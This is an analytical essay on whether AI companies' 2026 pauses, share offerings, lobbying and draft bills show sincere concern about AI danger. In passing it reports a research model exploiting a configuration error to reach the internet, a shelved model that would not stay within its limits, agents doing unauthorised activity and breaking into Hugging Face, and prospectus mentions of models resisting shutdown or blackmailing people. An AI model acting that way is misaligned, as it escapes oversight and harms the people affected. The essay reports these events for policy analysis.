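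The pauses had little visible effect on sales. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the same month. In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company backing Amodei's call to slow down had publicly named a future model it would delay in response. Astra might have come out in August if OpenAI hadn't paused, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the company's original schedule.

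OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which would mean it began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but it probably dropped a digit, since other reports say 20 September. The earlier date would mean that OpenAI waited more than two weeks to act.

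OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The delay shows how hard it is for outsiders to observe a pause. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, had found other flaws in OpenAI's systems. They said they had not verified the company's repairs. OpenAI later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

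On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. Shelving a finished product is a clearer sacrifice than interrupting training for a fortnight, and the public learned about this decision from a newspaper. But a model that oversteps its instructions is also a poor product and a legal risk, especially for a company that has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

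The July break-ins gave both companies good reason to fear lawsuits and further break-ins, even if they did not fear a wider catastrophe. If, to use invented numbers, nine in ten sincerely worried companies and eight in ten purely strategic ones would have paused after such incidents, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, and the pause would be almost worthless as evidence of sincerity. Listeners also should not count each pause since July as separate evidence, because the same incidents help explain them all.

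### Two share offerings

In mid-September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said it would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so "given everything happening with safety", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026). He later said OpenAI would wait until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models. He argued that going public during such a change could press the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026).

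OpenAI probably gave up very little by delaying its IPO. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date. She also said the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion more from private investors, and in October it was hurrying to secure their commitments before Anthropic's offering, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports. Altman's words will be stronger evidence of sincerity if OpenAI still can't vouch for its models in 2027 and stays private.

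Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest share offering in history. It raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion privately. Its seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. They owned about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

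Karpf took the decision to go public as a sign that Amodei isn't very worried. Amodei could reply that his strategy depends on staying near the front, which takes enormous amounts of money. But Altman's point about investors applies to Anthropic too. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Goldman Sachs doesn't expect the company to generate positive annual free cash flow until 2030. Anthropic may therefore need investors' goodwill for years, and they may resist a long pause.

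Amodei announced Anthropic's longest specific delay of 2026 eleven days after the offering. Marcus suggested that the talk of slowing down was only marketing for the offering, but in that case the company would have had less reason to slow down once it had the money. A less flattering explanation for the timing is that announcing a delay earlier might have lowered the share price.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

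Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic also barred each new frontier model from doing research on its successors for 14 days. Anthropic presents both as voluntary first steps towards the law Amodei wants.

The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion. Six weeks of growth at that pace would add about $14 billion, but a six-week delay would set back far less than that, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models. If a tenth of the growth depended on the delayed model, a year's lag would cost about $1.4 billion in revenue. Anthropic could easily afford that but would notice it, since it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

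The 14-day rule looks like a smaller sacrifice. According to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks, but an older model can presumably do them while the new one waits. The company released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks later. At that pace, the rule would keep each new model idle for about a sixth of the time before the next release. The delay could matter much more if each new model were a far better researcher than the last.

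Outsiders must rely mainly on Anthropic's word for both measures. AI models often arrive late for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had planned to release Opus 3.5 in 2024, but that November Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. A company whose next model was already running late could claim it was delaying the model for safety. An embedded evaluator could check such a claim by comparing the delay with earlier schedules and with the company's plans for its chips.

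### What a purely strategic company would have done

The table sorts the companies' main acts by Quek's four kinds of cost, though several acts involve more than one kind. The last column gives the most plausible reason a company with no fears about AI would do the same thing.

| Act | Kind of cost | What outsiders could check | Strategic reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2, 2019 | Sunk, but small | The full model, nine months later | Publicity |
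| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Sunk | Little at the time | Too small to serve many users |
| Anthropic promises to pause, 2023 to 2026 | Tied hands, until it withdrew the promise | The text of the promise | Reputation |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Sunk | Who could use it | Liability, publicity or scarce chips |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks, April 2026 | Reducible | Little | Better models |
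| OpenAI and Anthropic pause training, August and September 2026 | Sunk, plus installments for monitoring | Little | Security and liability |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Sunk | Whether it is on sale | An unreliable product |
| OpenAI puts off its share offering, September 2026 | Weakly tied hands | Whether it goes public | It already expected to wait until 2027 |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Sunk | Little without inside access | Goodwill, or an ordinary delay |
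| Anthropic sets its 14-day rule, November 2026 | Installment | Little without inside access | Low cost |

The first Claude is the hardest case to explain as strategy, because Anthropic gave up a chance to lead a new market without gaining publicity. GPT-2 and OpenAI's share offering are the easiest, since OpenAI gave up almost nothing. Quek's experiments suggest that people infer little from small sunk costs, and most of the recent sacrifices are small for companies worth about a trillion dollars or more.

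Amodei disputes that Anthropic gives up only small things. In his reply to Calvin he listed costly decisions, including aggressive filters against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a recent gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that the items on the list came at substantial cost, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them. Calvin's own list included a team to design chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated the calls to slow down.

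The gift is probably the largest sacrifice on Amodei's list. If it means 5 per cent of the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion at the offer price. It is evidence that Anthropic's leaders want more than money, but weaker evidence that they believe their warnings, because someone who thought AI perfectly safe might also give away a fortune. The biological filters are more direct evidence of that belief, because they restrict the company's own product to prevent one of the harms it describes, and Anthropic pays for them every day. A company worried only about lawsuits might still want some filters, though perhaps weaker ones.

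### Why not stop?

Sacks argued that people who expect frontier AI to end humanity wouldn't build it, and the companies' own statements support his case. Altman, whose company builds and sells frontier AI, told Fortune that a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was "unacceptable", though he also said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down, and that he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

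The companies' main reply is that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get ahead and because AI will bring great benefits. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people couldn't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz doubts that it would. NDTV Profit reports a similar commitment from OpenAI, which said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

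Anthropic's history partly supports the reply. The company held Claude back from release in 2022, but ChatGPT still set off a commercial race within months. One case can't prove much, and ChatGPT's success owed a lot to luck and good design, but Anthropic's restraint clearly wasn't enough to prevent the race.

The argument depends on quantities that nobody can measure. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company stays in the race. If it leaves and its customers and engineers go to careless rivals, the chance might rise to 12 per cent. If its departure takes pressure off those rivals and shocks governments into acting, the chance might fall to 7 per cent. Staying is right only in the first case. The company has to guess which case it is in, and guessing the first will earn it billions of dollars.

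The reply is also stronger against stopping than against slowing down. After the White House signed a voluntary safety accord with the big AI companies in September, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since accepted that Anthropic could have handled the comment better, and in a footnote to his November essay he makes the weaker claim that his Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could lose some of its position without losing all of its influence. A company that used the danger from rivals to reject even a few weeks' delay would be claiming more than the argument supports.

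A cynical company will keep building frontier models, and so will a sincere one that stays in the race to influence it. The two should behave differently when safety conflicts with profit and no scandal forces the choice. Anthropic's current policy allows for a pause when the company has a significant lead, so a good test would be whether it uses such a lead to do safety work or to win more customers. A pause would be better evidence of sincerity if the company announced beforehand what results would end it, and let outsiders confirm that training had stopped and that those results had been achieved.

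A company could also offer to stop for a fixed period if named rivals did the same under inspection. Anthropic has said it wants a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company promised in June to "take actions" to help build one. An insincere company could safely make such an offer if it expected its rivals to refuse, as Baruch and Gromyko may have done. Its sincerity would become clearer if a rival accepted and the company had to let inspectors in.

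OpenAI would look less sincere if it released GPT-6.1 Astra without fixing the fault that made it shelve the model, as would Anthropic if it made exceptions to its 14-day rule. Anthropic will be most tempted to break that rule when a rival has just released a better model, and embedded evaluators could see whether it still waited.

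## What the companies tell lawmakers and investors

Anthropic can drop its 14-day rule at any time, and the rule binds nobody else. A law would bind its rivals too, so the details of the laws a company asks for show whom it is willing to restrain. AI companies also describe the danger to several audiences. They want lawmakers to pass some rules and reject others, investors to buy shares without suing later, and the public to trust them. A company is easier to believe if it describes the danger the same way to all three.

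### Who would pay for Amodei's five rules

Amodei's outline of 30 November has five parts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and an agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

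Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column with a fuller summary, adds that companies would have to disclose serious incidents and let testers attack the defences around their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

The table gives rough estimates of who would bear the cost of each rule if the law exempted small developers.

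| Rule | Anthropic | Large rivals | Small firms | Publishers of open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Little, since it already writes them | More for those that publish less now | None if exempt | Some, before each release |
| Testing, with power to block | Delays, and perhaps the loss of a model | The same | None if exempt, heavy otherwise | Heavy, since they can't recall a model |
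| Embedded evaluators | Little, since it already has some | Little for OpenAI, more for others | None if exempt | Some disruption |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Heavy | Heavy if their models do much of the research | Almost none | Little, unless they automate research |
| Safety thresholds | Heavy while it leads | Heavy for the leader, helpful to those behind | None if exempt | Heavy if open models can't pass |

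Anthropic already does much of what the rules on risk assessments and evaluators would require, so a law would mostly burden other companies. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company that thought the practices necessary and one that wanted to hamper its rivals would both ask for such a law. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, values the risk reports because they have often embarrassed the companies that wrote them. But he doubts that a law could stop xAI or Meta from gaming them, and he accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California and another for its own use.

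The waiting period is harder to explain as a way to hurt competitors. About twelve weeks passed between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up 71 to 107 per cent of that time. At that pace, a new model might not start work on its successor until the successor was nearly finished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as making this kind of self-improvement the core of its business plan. American rivals would also have to wait, so Anthropic might keep its position relative to them, but it would give up speed that it tells investors it needs. The rule would barely affect start-ups that don't use AI to build frontier models.

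Publishers of open models, who let anyone download the weights, have more to fear from the rules on testing and security. A regulator can order Anthropic to switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. In June, Amodei also proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that developers of advanced models be required to protect their weights from theft. That requirement makes little sense for a company that gives its weights away, so lawmakers would have to exempt such companies or in effect ban open release. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so it would be asking for a restriction that affects only other developers.

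### Fixed costs and the size of the exemption

If audits and assessments cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), the expense would equal 0.025 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in annual sales. Waiting for approval would also do more harm to a firm with one product than to a firm that can keep selling older models.

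In August, Sacks stressed the delays he expected when he attacked a plan by Demis Hassabis for a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had praised the plan. According to Freedom Bunker, Sacks called the "self-regulatory" label a fig leaf for a government agency and predicted that models would be held up awaiting permission while China moved ahead.

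The usual reply is that a law can exempt small firms, but the strength of that reply depends on how the law defines them. Regulators often measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He discussed the threshold again on 30 November. Leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

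A rough calculation supports him. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million and 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, and that cost will fall as chips improve.

Lawmakers can avoid this problem by adding a revenue test. California's SB 53, a 2025 AI transparency law, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare says revenue thresholds of this size shield smaller laboratories, but adds that start-ups dispute whether the exemptions free them from the burden. The start-ups may be right if large customers demand the same audits from every supplier. A revenue test could also let a laboratory with billions from investors and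 nothing yet on sale escape the rules while training a very dangerous model.

Sacks's objection is therefore sound against a low threshold with no exemption for small firms. But Congress can address it by raising the threshold, without giving up audits. If Anthropic were offered a higher threshold and fought to keep it at 10²⁵, Sacks's account of the company's motives would become much more persuasive.

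### What the companies asked for earlier

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Eight days later he said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then in draft. He soon withdrew the threat. That June, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the act's "high-risk" category. The text the European Parliament approved did not put them in that category.

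OpenAI could consistently want strict licences for future superhuman models and light rules for GPT-3, which was not very dangerous. But it publicly welcomed a licensing requirement that Congress was unlikely to adopt soon, while privately resisting European rules that were close to becoming law and would have covered products it was already selling.

California's SB 1047 was a similar test for the companies in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and got many of them. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company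 xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it.

The companies disagreed again over SB 53, which replaced most of those duties with disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted European or federal commitments. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei listed supporting SB 53 among Anthropic's sacrifices, saying that it was politically dangerous and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version.

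The political risk was real, since Sacks attacked Anthropic over state regulation within weeks. Complying required little of the company. Amodei had said in a June 2025 newspaper article that Anthropic already released the kind of information he wanted a federal law to require, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He wanted the law because companies might stop publishing such details as their models became more powerful.

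SB 813, another California bill from 2025, would let developers have their AI models certified by private bodies approved by the state. In the original version, a certificate gave the developer a defence against lawsuits over harm. A company might support such a bill for the legal protection alone. But in a passage of his November outline quoted on thezvi, Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. That position could cost Anthropic a great deal if one of its models caused a disaster.

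OpenAI's requests have become more detailed since 2023. Its June 2026 blueprint proposed a stronger federal centre for testing frontier models and measuring self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments that the blueprint's obligations depend on earlier steps that OpenAI did not specify. Until someone takes those steps, a company can support the obligations without having to meet them.

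### The leaked bill

In an essay that same month, Amodei wrote that the government should now have the power to block a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. He explained that Anthropic had asked only for transparency in earlier years because laws written before anyone understood the risks might have been useless or burdensome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the proposal as a call to go beyond Trump's executive order on AI.

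On 16 October Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. It would give the government much weaker power to block models. The government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge to stop a model, and no other agency could stop one on its own authority.

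SB 53 has similar figures but uses them to define the catastrophic risks that companies must assess and report. A reasonable threshold for reporting can be far too high for an emergency order, especially if officials must also prove that the danger is imminent.

| | Anthropic's public position, June 2026 | Its draft bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Government may block release for unacceptable risk | Only a judge, and only for imminent catastrophe | Government may block release, training or internal use, after a set procedure |
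| State laws | "Surgical" pre-emption | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States free to go further in most areas |
| Lawsuits | Not a main subject | Keeps state common law on liability | Compliance gives no protection |

The June wording on state laws comes from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which the company published alongside Amodei's essay of the same name. Pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws, matters because California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws and Congress has not.

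Safety advocates were furious about the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He and others preferred the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that gives officials more power to write rules and halt models. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government acting against it than of the government being unable to act against anyone.

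The company had recent reason for such a fear. Export controls forced it to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June, and it could not restore access until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the draft "pretty reasonable" though weaker than FRONTIER in important ways. He pointed out that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. He also thought the draft improved on FRONTIER by keeping auditors in place continuously and giving them better access to information.

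Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that some members of Congress would not support an AI law unless it also limited regulation. He promised to make it clearer that states could still regulate evaluators and a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that by 20 October the company had said it would revise the bill.

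The draft is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the company's essays, because Anthropic did not write it to impress the public. It was also an opening offer to a Republican Congress, so it shows what Anthropic was willing to trade, not everything it hoped for. Anthropic would have given up state laws and fast federal action in return for audits and disclosure. A company that expected catastrophe within a year or two would have had good reason to refuse that trade, though it might have accepted if it thought Congress would otherwise pass nothing.

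Sacks and the safety advocates objected to different parts of the draft bill, and both complaints were partly justified. The low compute threshold could have burdened start-ups, as Sacks said, and the weak blocking power it gave officials would have protected Anthropic and its largest rivals from the government. A better bill would have covered fewer firms and given officials more power over them.

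### From "untenable" to urging a slowdown

In January 2026 Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he urged companies and democratic governments to slow down together.

The change is smaller than it appears from the two statements. The January essay also proposed denying China advanced chips and using the resulting lead to build AI more carefully, and Amodei still opposes a full pause. Between the essays, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which could reasonably have made an honest person more worried.

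His company's position had also changed. Its revenue had soared, and a general slowdown suits a company near the front better than one trying to catch up. The timing fits both explanations, so it does little to show which is right. Amodei's support for export controls is ambiguous in the same way, because the controls close a market to American firms but also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

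On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei writes that it advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had asked for. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the companies risked little by signing. Companies that disagree sharply about the danger all signed, so a signature is almost no help in judging how worried a company is.

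### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover "risk factors", compared with 38 of about 250 in SpaceX's. One of these factors is that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also mentioned models that resist shutdown or blackmail people to avoid it.

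A risk warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the company thinks the danger is likely. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company whose prospectus contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact that it had to disclose, even if nobody meant to deceive them. The penalty falls mostly on omissions, so a company has little to lose by listing an unlikely danger, and doing so may help its defence if the danger arrives. A company that put the chance of human extinction at one in ten and a company that put it at one in 100,000 would probably both include a warning about it. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

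The risks a company emphasises reveal more than the full list. Before Anthropic's IPO filing, The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophe as regulatory trouble, damaged reputation and liability, because securities law treats losing money as the worst outcome for an investor. That is largely what happened. For example, Anthropic warned that its models might develop faster than its safeguards, and that this "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the company used the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times but declined to assure investors that it would achieve that purpose.

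Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If so, the filing is evidence against the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch to investors, since a company that thought fear would help sell shares would have put more of it in the prospectus. The evidence is weak, because lawyers' caution could also explain the bland tone. Still, it suggests that Anthropic had a commercial interest in sounding like a normal company when it addressed investors.

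Mowshowitz also read the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model on its own, and the company also put new frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better. Either its plans had changed or it did not count a delay of a few weeks as that kind of slowdown. Ordinary shareholders could not have stopped the company, because its seven founders largely control it through a special class of shares. This makes investors less likely to force Anthropic to break its promises, but it also means that those promises depend on the founders.

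### What the accusers stand to gain

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks and his investment firm had kept stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied that he had a conflict of interest. Brivael Le Pogam, who called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", co-founded an AI video start-up. Both men would probably benefit from light regulation, so their complaints are unsurprising. But anyone can check Sacks's point about 10²⁵ FLOPs with a calculator, and Le Pogam's warning that nobody has a plan for controlling the regulators would be just as good from someone with no stake in AI. Their interests matter more when they make claims about Amodei's motives.

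Publishers of open models and the companies that build on those models also have money at stake. Sacks has argued that small specialised models put pressure on closed providers by offering lower prices and faster answers. If he is right, Anthropic would gain from rules that burdened those models, and their publishers would gain from defeating the rules. Neither side's financial interest shows whether publishing a powerful model is safe.

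The same conflict appears in election spending. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. It favours a single national framework over state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored that state's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. Amodei wrote in June that the company also intended to spend substantial money supporting its legislative proposals.

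The donors can't get this money back, but their payments are better evidence of which laws they want than of what they believe about the danger. Brockman used his own money, not OpenAI's, and a person can want both a national law and limits on superintelligence. Still, his fund attacked the person who wrote an AI safety law a year before he and Altman publicly asked for limits of their own. His request would be more believable if he spent as much on getting those limits enacted.

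Some accusers want more regulation than the companies do. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, and he may win votes by attacking a trillion-dollar company. Safety organisations raise money by warning about AI. Bores's criticism of Anthropic's leaked draft deserves a little more weight than Casar's criticism, because Bores and Anthropic had a common opponent in Leading the Future.

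### Asking for the rule that would hurt most

On the day Amodei first called for a slowdown, the engineer Jake Gold, in *An open letter to Dario* (2026), asked him to prove he meant it by supporting a law that would make companies publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks every rule Amodei has requested will end in regulatory capture because only the big laboratories understand the technology well enough to write the rules.

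Gold's proposal would hurt Anthropic. If anyone could run Claude, rival hosts would offer it for little more than the cost of the computing power, and Anthropic would struggle to recover what it spent on training. Companies would have less money and less reason to train the next model, which is how Gold expects the law to slow them down. Gold also stands to gain, because he builds AI infrastructure and his industry could use the best models without paying their developers.

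But Gold's law would also increase the dangers Amodei describes. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work because requests pass through computers it controls. Someone with the weights could run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Nobody could withdraw the model if testers later found it helped people make a pathogen. The law also exempts models that companies keep to themselves, so a company could stop selling its best model and use it privately to build the next one, which is the activity Amodei most wants to slow.

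Amodei would therefore reject Gold's law whether he was sincere and worried about safety or cynical and worried about money, so his refusal doesn't show which he is. A fair test needs a rule that a company's stated fears give it reason to support, even though the rule would cost it a lot of money.

The waiting period comes fairly close to passing that test. Support for a strong power to block models would be a better test, because a company that believes its products could escape control should want someone to be able to stop them. Anthropic can reasonably ask for protection against a vindictive president, such as an independent agency and quick court appeals. If it got that protection and still insisted that officials prove an imminent threat to more than 50 people before acting, its warnings would be much harder to believe.

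## What employees and former employees say

Executives decide which rules an AI company asks for, but its researchers often know more about how its models behave. Some of these researchers have warned the public, and a few have resigned. Outsiders can't examine the unreleased models these researchers describe, so they have to judge how credible the researchers are.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layman can choose between experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

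Goldman thought track records might be the most useful of these, because many claims that only an expert can judge today will be easy to judge later. Ordinary people can't work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of how AI might develop up to 2026. He correctly predicted models that reason step by step and training runs costing $100 million, but he overestimated how far AI propaganda would divide the internet. This record is a good reason to listen to him about what AI will soon be able to do, but nobody has a track record on controlling a superintelligence.

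A layman who can't follow the experts' arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman counts this as weak evidence of expertise, since a well-coached speaker can also sound well informed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, is more pessimistic about whether laymen can reliably reach a better judgement this way.

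A layman can often find out what interests an expert has. If two experts disagree and only one has a reason to lie, the layman should trust the other more. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was harder to deal with, because a second expert will have it too. Most people who can describe an AI company's unreleased models have worked there, and many own shares in the company.

### When a hundred witnesses count as one

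Agreement among experts can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement tells a listener nothing new, however reliable the guru is. If X and Y both make a claim, the likelihood ratio of their joint testimony is

(chance X makes the claim if it is true ÷ chance X makes it if it is false) × (chance Y agrees with X if it is true ÷ chance Y agrees with X if it is false).

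If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, even if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and a hundred employees then tell him that it is. Each of their sources would report a danger 60 per cent of the time if it existed and 50 per cent of the time if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

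| Where the 100 employees got their belief | Combined likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All repeat one source | 1.2 | 12 per cent |
| Ten groups of ten, each repeating its own source | 6.2 | 41 per cent |
| Each has an independent source | About 83 million | Almost 100 per cent |

The last row is unrealistic because a hundred independent sources this unreliable would almost never all agree. If they did, the listener should suspect that they shared a source.

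Employees of an AI company see many of the same test results, talk to the same colleagues and read the same essays, so their opinions are only partly independent. A researcher who agrees with a colleague's result adds much more evidence if he reran the test and could have found a mistake than if he only read the result in a company message.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, as the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox. Kokotajlo resigned that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he believed this would cost his family about 85 per cent of its wealth.

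After Piper's article, Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and dropped the terms. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he didn't know he would when he refused to sign, so his refusal is still good evidence of his sincerity. Because of the agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI in earlier years is very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

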